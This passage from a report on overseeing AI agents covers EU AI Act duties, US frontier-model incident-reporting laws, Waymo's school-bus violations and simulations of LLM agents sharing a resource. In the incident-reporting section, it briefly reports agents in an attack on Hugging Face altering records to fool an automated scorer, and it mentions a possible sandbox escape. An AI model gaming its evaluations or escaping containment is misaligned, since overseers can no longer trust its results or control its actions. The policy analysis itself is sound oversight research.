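Wikipedia's patrollers and Cloudflare monitor agents voluntarily, but the European Union's AI Act and a few American state laws require some monitoring, along with reports to the authorities after serious harm. The AI Act, the broadest of these laws, entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of certain products and systems for listed uses such as recruitment, education and the courts. Most agents that edit websites or contribute code probably fall outside that category.

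### Providers, deployers and operators

The Act places duties mainly on "providers" and "deployers". According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider is whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

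A model provider is therefore a provider under the Act. An operator is usually a deployer but may also be a provider. If the tour company in the museum example subscribes to a finished agent product, the seller is the provider of the system and the tour company is the deployer. If the tour company builds its own agent on a rented model, it is both provider and deployer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators then have two things to regulate, the model and the agent, with a different company responsible for each. The Act uses "operator" more broadly than this report does, to include providers, deployers, importers and distributors.

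Someone who runs an agent as a hobby isn't a deployer under the Act. MJ Rathbun's operator, who called the agent a social experiment, might well not be a deployer either, if EU law applied to them. The Act also exempts many free and open-source systems, though not from the high-risk or disclosure rules.

### What the Act requires, and since when

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | When it applies |
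|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12: logs | Providers of high-risk systems | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 26: monitoring in use | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it poses a risk, tell the provider about serious incidents, and keep logs they control for at least six months | The same dates as Article 12 |
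| Article 50: disclosure | Providers and deployers of certain systems, high-risk or not | Let people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and mark or label some generated content | Since 2 August 2026, with a delay until 2 December for marking by systems already on the market |
| Article 72: monitoring after sale | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and review experience from use, and correct problems | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
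| Article 73: serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | Report to a national authority, normally within 15 days | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 55: the most capable models | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission since 2 August 2026 |

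The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act and set the later dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, but they probably apply to almost no one yet. They cover only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Systems already on the market when those rules take effect will generally be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Companies update agent products often, so whether these products stay exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans that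 Article 72 requires.

Once Article 73 takes practical effect, it will cover four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider will have two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten to report a death and 15 in most other cases. It can send an incomplete report first. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days.

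The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one aim of these reports. However, Sidhu and colleagues note that the definition of a reportable incident leaves out near misses. If an agent tried and failed to break into a hospital's records, its provider would probably not have to report it, even though the attempt is the kind of early warning a regulator would want.

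The duty to monitor a system in use has a gap too. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that providers must design ways for people to oversee a high-risk system, but deployers aren't clearly obliged to use them. For example, a provider might build a screen for approving large batches of edits, and the tour company might switch it off. The provider could forbid this in its instructions, which deployers have to follow, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the general duty to follow instructions covers complex oversight arrangements.

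### An agent that damages a travel guide

Suppose the tour company's agent malfunctions and overwrites 20,000 entries in the travel guide. The extra load also takes the site offline for a weekend, and volunteers spend 300 hours restoring the text. Assume that everyone involved is in the EU and that the rules postponed until December 2027 already apply.

The Act doesn't require the tour company to keep logs if it built the agent only to correct opening hours, because that is not a high-risk use. Nannini and colleagues list coding and research agents under the disclosure rules of Article 50 rather than as high-risk. But AI uses are often hard to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40%.

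The answer could be different if the tour company had bought a general-purpose agent. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 under which the Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A vendor that sells one agent for every kind of office work might therefore have to build in logging, even for a customer who only corrects opening hours. Investigators could then be sure of finding a log, which they could not be if a narrower agent had done the same damage to the guide.

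Even the provider of a high-risk system would probably not have to report the incident. Nobody was hurt, a travel guide isn't critical infrastructure, and damage to entries that volunteers can restore is a weak example of serious harm to property. If the agent had also exposed volunteers' personal data, the provider might have to report a breach of fundamental-rights law.

The AI firm that supplied the model might have duties under Article 55, which covers models that were trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations or that the Commission designates. The firm would have to report a serious incident, but the weekend's damage probably doesn't qualify under this article either. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't address the similar duty in Article 55. The AI firm also might not learn of the damage unless someone complained.

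*Article 73* would not require anyone to tell the volunteers. Its full text on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires reports to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred, but not to the owner of a damaged website. The law firm Freshfields explains that if nobody knows where the incident occurred, the draft guidance uses the deployer's business location, which may be in a different country from the host. A rule like Article 73 would not have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia about the break-in to the Medicare portal, even after 15 days.

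Article 50 is the provision most likely to help the volunteers, and it already applies. If the agent replies to them on a discussion page, its provider must have designed it to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It's less clear that the Act requires notice for 20,000 silent edits. Deployers must label some AI-written text about matters of public interest, but opening hours may not count. Text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for is also exempt. The law firm Cobalt reports that the Commission has published guidelines on Article 50 and that there is a voluntary code on marking generated content. The volunteers would learn from a label that an AI system was involved, but not necessarily whom to contact.

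The host could complain to the national authority. It couldn't bring a claim under the Act, which gives individuals no right to sue, but it might have one under other laws. Knowing who sent the agent would help with either a complaint or a claim.

Requiring an operator or provider to tell the affected host directly would make more sense than setting a low threshold for reports to regulators. With a low threshold, if 10,000 operators each ran an agent that made ten mistakes a night, regulators would receive 100,000 reports a day and read few of them. If hosts were told directly, the volunteers could start repairs sooner, and each host would hear only about damage to its own site. The operator or provider would still have to notice what its agent had done.

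The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an unreleased research model. If a similar attack happened in Europe, lawyers might have to argue about whether an accidental escape from a sandbox counts as a real-world test.

### Incident reports in California and New York

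California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues see an advantage in basing rules on who the developer is, because officials don't have to decide in advance which uses of an agent are risky. But smaller companies can also build or run highly capable agents, and neither law would cover the tour company.

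| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same definition |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | State authorities |

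Sidhu and colleagues list four events that count as a critical safety incident. One is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or injury. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which in California means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A third is losing control of a model, if this causes death or injury.

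The fourth event requires no actual harm. A developer must report a model that uses deception to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The rule doesn't apply to evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour.

This fourth event might cover the attack on Hugging Face, even though the attack injured nobody. The agents altered records to fool an automated scorer during a hacking test, and the exception may not apply because the test was not designed to bring out deception. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company in that position has to judge how serious its own failure is before anyone outside knows about it.

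New York originally planned to base its trigger on deaths or serious injuries among at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. It adopted California's definition instead, so developers don't have to apply two separate tests. They still have to meet two deadlines, and the shorter one could require them to report an incident before they fully understand it.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, so an auditor doesn't have to wait for a company to decide that an incident is serious enough to report. After the alert of 27 June, for example, an auditor could have asked OpenAI's staff why they let the test continue. But an auditor examining a developer learns little about what its customers do with the model, and would probably not have found a fault in the tour company's own software.

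### Whether regulators can follow agents in use

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act relies too much on reports made at fixed times. A provider describes its model's risks when it puts the model on the market and updates the assessment from time to time. Customers then give agents new tools, permissions and tasks, so even an accurate report soon goes out of date. The researchers would prefer regulators to have continuing information about how agents behave in use, and suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information authorities already collect.

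The Act also leaves out some companies that hold evidence about an agent. For example, the maker of a tool the agent uses may be neither a model provider nor a system provider. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that a high-risk provider must investigate a serious incident but has no specific duty to report the result.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself, without waiting for periodic reports. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office direct responsibility for most agents whose model and system come from the same company. The office can order such a company to preserve records and provide access to the agent, and it can inspect the company's offices and copy data. It can use many of these powers after a complaint, before it opens a formal investigation.

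The Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for some failures to cooperate. A company with annual turnover of €20 billion could owe about €2.7 million a day. If the Office finds a breach, it can also charge the company for the full cost of the investigation.

These powers weaken the objection when an authority already has a suspect. If Wikimedia had linked its May outage to OpenAI and complained after August, the Office might have been able to order OpenAI to preserve its records and explain them. But the order couldn't have recovered records the company had already deleted. The powers are much less useful for discovering which of millions of ordinary agent runs went wrong.

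Responsibility for supervising the agents themselves is also divided. The Office would normally supervise OpenAI's own agent, but a national authority would supervise one that the tour company built on OpenAI's model. A national authority that suspects a company under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

The Office may lack the staff to fully use its powers. Gardhouse and colleagues put its workforce at 125 in late 2025, in six units that do much more than enforce rules on agents. METR had 30 people doing a narrower range of work. The independent experts who led the drafting of the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. Senior technical staff at the Office earned between $52,000 and $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR.

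The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack required three researchers on site for six days and about $400,000 of computing credits. The Office could presumably manage several investigations of that size each year. It couldn't read the records of every agent in use, since even OpenAI has to rely largely on software for that. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Act doesn't specify how the Office would get the computing power for its evaluations.

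They are therefore largely right about routine monitoring, although periodic reports are no longer the Commission's only source of information. Requiring more reports would add reading without making problems much easier to find. Companies could instead send the Office regular figures on how many harmful actions their monitors caught, how many complaints they received from hosts and how long they took to stop each agent. Investigators could then check a sample of these figures against the underlying records. Even a small team could compare companies this way, starting with those that have many complaints but few detected problems.

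### Public databases and outside evaluators

Public incident databases can include cases that companies have no legal duty to report. Sidhu and colleagues compare three of these databases. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harms and near misses from anyone. The AIAAIC Repository also includes events that might have caused harm. The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers only actual harm, which it finds through reports in reputable media.

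The damaged travel guide could enter the AI Incident Database if a volunteer wrote up the case, but might not appear in the OECD's collection unless a journalist covered it. These different rules make totals hard to compare. A rise in the number of cases could come from more harm, more press attention or more people willing to send in reports. The AI Incident Database encourages submissions with a public leaderboard, which brings in more cases but makes the database a poor measure of how often agents fail. The database also has no power to make a company hand over its logs.

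An evaluator inside an AI company could examine records that never reach a public database. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. How much this helps will depend on the terms of access. METR and Redwood's researchers arrived after the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI limited their review to certain dates. An evaluator already working inside OpenAI could have followed the agents' message board from May and asked why testing continued.

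An evaluator who needs the company's permission may hesitate to criticise it, particularly if the company can end the arrangement. A fixed term and the right to publish findings without approval, except for personal data and details that would help attackers, would make criticism easier. A right to contact affected hosts would also help, because if the evaluator could report only to the company's management, the travel guide's volunteers would still have to find out about an incident themselves.

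## Driverless taxis watched by cities, schools and regulators

Anyone who sees a driverless taxi break a rule can read its number plate, whereas the volunteers who run a travel guide may never learn who sent the agent that damaged it. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, owns its taxis and develops the software that drives them, so there is little doubt about which company to contact. But a fine does not by itself change how the car drives. In Austin, Texas, a school district easily identified the Waymo taxis that illegally passed its school buses, but more taxis passed them illegally after the company said it had fixed the problem.

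### How the school district found the violations

Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped for a school bus showing its stop signals. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News. The cameras automatically send possible violations to BusPatrol, the system's supplier, whose staff discard the doubtful ones, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The district's own police review the rest and mail a citation to the car's registered owner. The registered owner of a Waymo taxi is Waymo LLC, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

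The Austin school district had footage of Waymo taxis illegally passing its buses as early as the first week of school in August, but it apparently didn't see a pattern until weeks later. Its bus drivers hadn't reported any problem with Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district reviewed its footage because of an incident in Atlanta. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi there stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists media reports as the prompt.

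On 20 November, Austin ISD's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a taxi drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the taxi, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

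NHTSA soon learned of the letter. On 24 November, the director of its defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on a recall eight days later.

### Why the software fix wasn't enough

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the fault. Waymo's taxis are designed to stay out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predict what other road users will do. After that, a taxi waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

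Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The recall, filed on 10 December after the repair was complete, put the fault and the fix on the public record, where regulators could later check the company's claims.

The district's figures divide into three periods:

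| Period | State of the fix | Violations recorded in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025 | Not yet installed | 14 |
| 5 to 14 November 2025 | Waymo was updating its vehicles | 5 |
| 17 November 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Installed on every affected vehicle | 5 |

In its letter, the district cited the middle five violations as proof that the updates weren't working. They are weak evidence, because some taxis may still have been running the old software. A violation on 1 December is stronger evidence. By then every taxi had the update, and the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a full minute, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

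The fix may still have helped. If three weeks of the last period were school holidays, the rate fell from about 1.5 violations a week to 0.9. But the numbers are small, and even at the old rate the district would have had about a one in six chance of recording five or fewer violations.

There was probably more than one fault. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the behaviour in the recall, all from 25 September or later. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven either had another cause or weren't among the citations Waymo had identified. The August violations are especially hard to attribute to this fault, because Waymo didn't deploy the release broadly until mid-September. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations involving Atlanta's schools since May 2025, three months before the release.

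One violation in January had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, reconstructed it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the taxis, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still out.

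Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the taxi did. The software had been more cautious than those drivers until a person gave it the wrong answer. Holding an agent's edits for human approval could fail in the same way, particularly if the reviewer is far from the scene and has only a few seconds to decide. Two days after the incident, the district recorded another violation, involving a bus on a route for pupils with special needs.

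On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. If its count includes the 19 that Austin recorded before then, at least 20 happened later. The five that Austin recorded by mid-January would be at most a quarter of those.

The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes a summer holiday, and a taxi can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation. The NTSB expected its own investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, so its conclusions may not appear until early 2027.

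### What each authority can see and demand

The district, NHTSA and the NTSB each had part of the evidence and different powers:

| Channel | What it can see | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus cameras | Vehicles that pass the district's buses | A citation mailed to the owner |
| Federal crash reports | Crashes that the company must report | A federal investigation |
| NHTSA defect investigation | Company records, vehicle video and exchanges with remote assistants | Penalties for failing to answer, and a review of whether a recall worked |
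| NTSB investigation | Evidence about selected incidents | Safety recommendations |

Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, companies must report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA then opened an investigation.

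The violations in Austin involved no collisions, so a system based on crash reports would probably have missed them. As with the European rules on serious incidents, near misses can fall outside mandatory reporting even when they reveal the same danger as a crash. The school district had its own cameras, so it didn't need to wait for Waymo to report the violations.

NHTSA can demand much more once it has a reason to investigate. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for video starting at least 30 seconds before each possible violation and ending at least 30 seconds after it, along with the software version, recordings of any remote assistance and an explanation of the vehicle's decisions. A company that doesn't answer promptly and fully can face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

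The agency also asked how often each vehicle encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, it's hard to assess Waymo's claim that its taxis are safer around school buses than human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the taxis safely handle thousands of such encounters a week nationwide. He also said human drivers once committed more than 10,000 violations a year around Austin's buses. Waymo's total of 24 is much smaller, but its taxis presumably account for little of the city's traffic. A fair comparison would divide violations by encounters for both groups, in the same places and at the same times of day.

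The local fines put little pressure on Waymo. Austin's citations were $300 each, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, so 24 citations would cost $7,200. Pratt (2026) reports in *TxDOT urges drivers to reduce speeds, eliminate distractions near campuses* that a human driver in Texas can be fined up to $1,250 for a first offence and lose their licence for repeated ones. The risk of losing a licence gives a driver a stronger reason to change than a small bill gives a company. The federal investigations and the publicity probably worried Waymo more than the fines did.

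A permit could give an authority more leverage if it let the authority restrict or suspend a company's service over repeated violations. The company would then risk losing future access as well as paying a fine. On Ostrom's canals, the risk of losing future access mattered most for deterrence. The school district could only ask Waymo to stay away at certain hours, and Waymo could refuse.

An officer who sees a driverless taxi make an illegal turn has nobody in the driver's seat to ticket. Austin's ordinance avoids this problem in school-bus cases by holding the registered owner responsible. Where the law allows only a driver to be ticketed, a legislature could let officers send a notice to the company instead, with a copy to the authority that grants its permit. Even without a fine, these notices could show that the same fault was occurring across a city.

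Ordinary tickets can also reveal patterns. The headline of Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) attributes 77% of the tickets to a single behaviour. Waymo may be able to prevent most of these tickets with one change, whereas the city would have had to persuade 64 human drivers to park differently if each had received one. Waymo could also decide that paying the tickets is cheaper.

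### What people on the street can add

People on the street can report dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. One public report in Atlanta prompted a federal investigation and led Austin to find violations in footage it already had. However, Waymo says it found the first known case of the fault through its own monitoring, so its engineers might have fixed the software without the report.

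Emergency workers are well placed to notice some failures. In March 2026, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a self-driving vehicle had blocked an ambulance after a shooting in Austin. According to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026), Waymo's taxis froze and blocked other cars during a major power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. A firefighter stuck behind a stopped taxi can see that it's in the way but can't tell whether it has misread the road or is waiting for a remote assistant.

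Complaints are more useful when they reach someone who can compare them. If ten firefighters in different districts each report a driverless taxi blocking a street, their supervisors may treat the reports as unrelated. A city that records the time, place and vehicle for each incident can check whether the incidents followed the same software update.

Austin's school district also helped Waymo investigate. In December, it lent the company seven buses for a four-hour test, School Transportation News reports. Waymo collected data on the buses' signals, which vary in appearance. This was a sensible way to find the fault, but it meant a publicly funded district was helping a private company test its product. Waymo still didn't agree to pause during school-bus hours.

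### One correction for the whole fleet

The district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, told The Texas Tribune that ticketed human drivers tend not to reoffend but "the Waymos were not learning". FOX 7 Austin reported that about 98% of drivers cited in Austin don't receive another citation.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo. A person usually drives one car and meets a limited number of school buses, while Waymo is the registered owner of a whole fleet. If 24 different taxis committed the 24 violations, no taxi committed more than one either. But Pickford had reason to expect more from Waymo, because its taxis all use the same software and the company can correct the others after one makes a mistake, before they repeat it.

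Fining one human driver doesn't teach the others anything, so a city has to keep catching new offenders. Waymo, by contrast, repaired the software in 3,067 vehicles in 12 days, though the fault had spread through the same connection between them. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so it covered about 14 million miles in the seven weeks between the broad release of the faulty software and the start of the repair.

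A company can limit this risk by installing a new release on a few vehicles first and comparing them with the rest. Waymo also installed the repair in stages after checking it. That is prudent because a rushed repair might introduce another fault, but it leaves some vehicles with the original fault for longer.

Waymo can restrict its whole fleet before it has found a remedy for a safety problem. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty taxis encountered a flooded section of road it couldn't safely cross. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the company tightened its bad-weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day. According to NHTSA (2026), every affected vehicle had this interim update by then, while Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

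Waymo similarly restricted motorway driving after discovering that its taxis might enter closed motorway construction zones and keep driving at speed. The restriction applied while engineers looked for the causes. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and began resuming motorway service on 25 June (NHTSA, 2026).

The company could therefore have restricted its service in Austin while it investigated the school-bus violations. The district's demand would have kept the taxis off the road for more than eight hours each school day, including the busiest commuting times, which may explain why Waymo refused. A smaller restriction, such as avoiding streets with bus stops when children were boarding, might have been easier to accept. The district could have supplied the routes and times, and its cameras would have shown whether the change worked.

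### What software agents lack

A taxi's number plate links what a witness saw to a registered owner. A software agent may have only an account name, which its operator can replace if the account is blocked. A signed web request is more like a number plate, but many agents don't sign their requests, and the signature may identify a model provider rather than the tour company that sent the agent.

Permits are also rare for software agents. Wikipedia's bot approval process is an exception, but it covers only one site, and an operator refused there can run the same agent elsewhere without disclosing the refusal. By contrast, a taxi company that loses permission to operate in a city can't easily return with 3,000 cars under a new name.

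The third difference is that Waymo owned all its vehicles and knew what software each was running, so it could work out which ones needed a repair. A company that runs an agent service on its own servers may be able to do much the same. If its agent misread holiday notices, the company could correct the fault for every customer at once, including the tour company that had marked eleven museums as closed.

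Nobody has an equivalent list for agents that people run themselves. OpenClaw's developers could publish a fix, but they couldn't be sure every operator had installed it. They also couldn't remove an instruction an operator had added, such as the one telling MJ Rathbun not to stand down. Each copy can behave differently, and some operators may be impossible to find.

Agent developers could borrow part of the taxi system by labeling each action with a product name and software version. If volunteers on several sites noticed the same mistake, they could tell whether one release was responsible and report it to the developer. Hosts would need a way to verify the label, and the version number would help only with faults in the shared software. If the tour company had written a bad instruction itself, updating the product would not stop its agent from repeating the mistake.

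## Experiments with language-model agents that share a resource

In the cases so far, people who caught an agent usually blocked it or changed its software, so it's hard to tell whether the agent would have behaved differently to avoid a penalty. Researchers can test this in simulations by adding a monitor or a fine and keeping everything else the same, although the agents play for points and lose nothing real.

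### The fishing task

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents draw on a shared resource. In its fishing task, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then learn how much each of them caught and discuss it in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than five tons remain, the fish population collapses permanently.

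The group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the first month's catch of 60 tons leaves 40, which grow to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month, the agents try to take 60 tons again and empty the lake.

The survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasts for 12 months. Each model had 15 runs, five on fishing and the rest on equivalent tasks about grazing and pollution. GPT-4o did best, with the resource lasting in eight runs (53%), followed by Claude 3 Opus with seven. For most models, the resource never lasted the full year.

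When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion between agents for the four best models, overuse rose by about 22%. Agents that could talk usually agreed on catch limits at or below the sustainable level, much as people did in Ostrom's experiments. The agents in GovSim had no way to fine or expel anyone.

Many of the failures seem to have come from poor prediction. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch on their own, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. The researchers also tried adding a sentence to the agents' memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, which is information a fine wouldn't have given them. Agents with this sentence lasted four months longer on average.

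In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit. Survival fell from eight of 15 runs to five. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less, but they could do nothing if it refused.

### Newer models and self-made laws

Newer models can look much better at sharing, but the result depends heavily on the game. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested four agents sharing a pool of money that doubled each round up to a limit. When the agents had equal power, five of the six models in the main results survived all 12 rounds in every run. The sixth, o4-mini, did so in two of five runs.

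GPT-4o was among the five models that always survived, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Under Borah's payoffs, an agent gives up less by holding back. Taking $3 earns it one point but reduces its share of what remains by three-quarters of a point. In GovSim, an agent keeps its whole catch and earns nothing that month for the fish it leaves.

Borah then let one agent, the "king", choose last and take as much of the remaining pool as it liked. GPT-5 went from surviving every run to surviving none, while GPT-4o still survived them all. In the surviving runs that Borah illustrates, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share. The deterrence formula would predict this, because by the last round the king had no future income from the pool to protect, so its V had fallen to zero.

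*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses a setup closer to GovSim's but lets the agents write laws. Five agents share a lake, and each needs seven units of fish per round. They can propose laws as short computer programs that limit catches, impose penalties, move savings or expel members. If a majority approves a law, the simulation enforces it in every later round.

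Rehm ran each of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times under each set of conditions. With plenty of fish, groups without laws got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs, compared with 75% for groups that could make laws. This difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.21 after correcting for six comparisons). When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, the rates were 0% without laws and 2.5% with the ability to make them.

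The agents often proposed expelling someone but rarely voted for it. Across the main runs, 1.6% of proposals whose preview named the member to be removed passed, compared with 35.4% of proposals for catch limits. Every member could vote, including those facing removal.

### Agents that can pay to punish

A group can also leave punishment to individuals, as long as some of them will pay for it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven agents over 15 rounds. Each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. The contributions are multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally, so the group earns the most if everyone contributes. But if all seven agents are in one group, a contributor gets back only 0.23 of each token.

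Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions can spend a token to take three from another member, or to give another member one. Keeping all 20 tokens gains an agent about 15. If the other six members each spend one token to punish it, it loses 18, so the penalties are large enough to deter free-riding if the agents use them.

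| Model | Runs | Average contribution, out of 20 | How often agents chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 1 | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 5 | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
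| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 5 | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 1 | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5 | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed 27% to 63% of their tokens, while the others contributed 69% to 94%. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it.

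The researchers' own table gives some reason to doubt that reasoning was the cause. o3-mini contributed more when they set it to reason harder, although they ran the high setting only once. The reasoning models also differ from the others in their training. Rehm compared the same models with extended reasoning on and off. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, turning it on raised survival from 2.5% to 27.5%. All eleven successful groups survived by shrinking their membership, so reasoning may have helped them work out what the game required without making them kinder.

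The sanctions seem to have had little effect on contributions. People in the original human experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded. Llama contributed about as much with hardly any punishment. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reduced the loss per punishment from three tokens to one, Llama's contributions stayed at 18.8 and o1-mini's at about 6. These were single runs, but contributions would probably have fallen if the agents had been contributing mainly to avoid punishment.

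The agents also had little chance to build a reputation for punishing free-riders. The researchers shuffled the agents' identifiers every round, so nobody could follow a particular agent from one round to the next.

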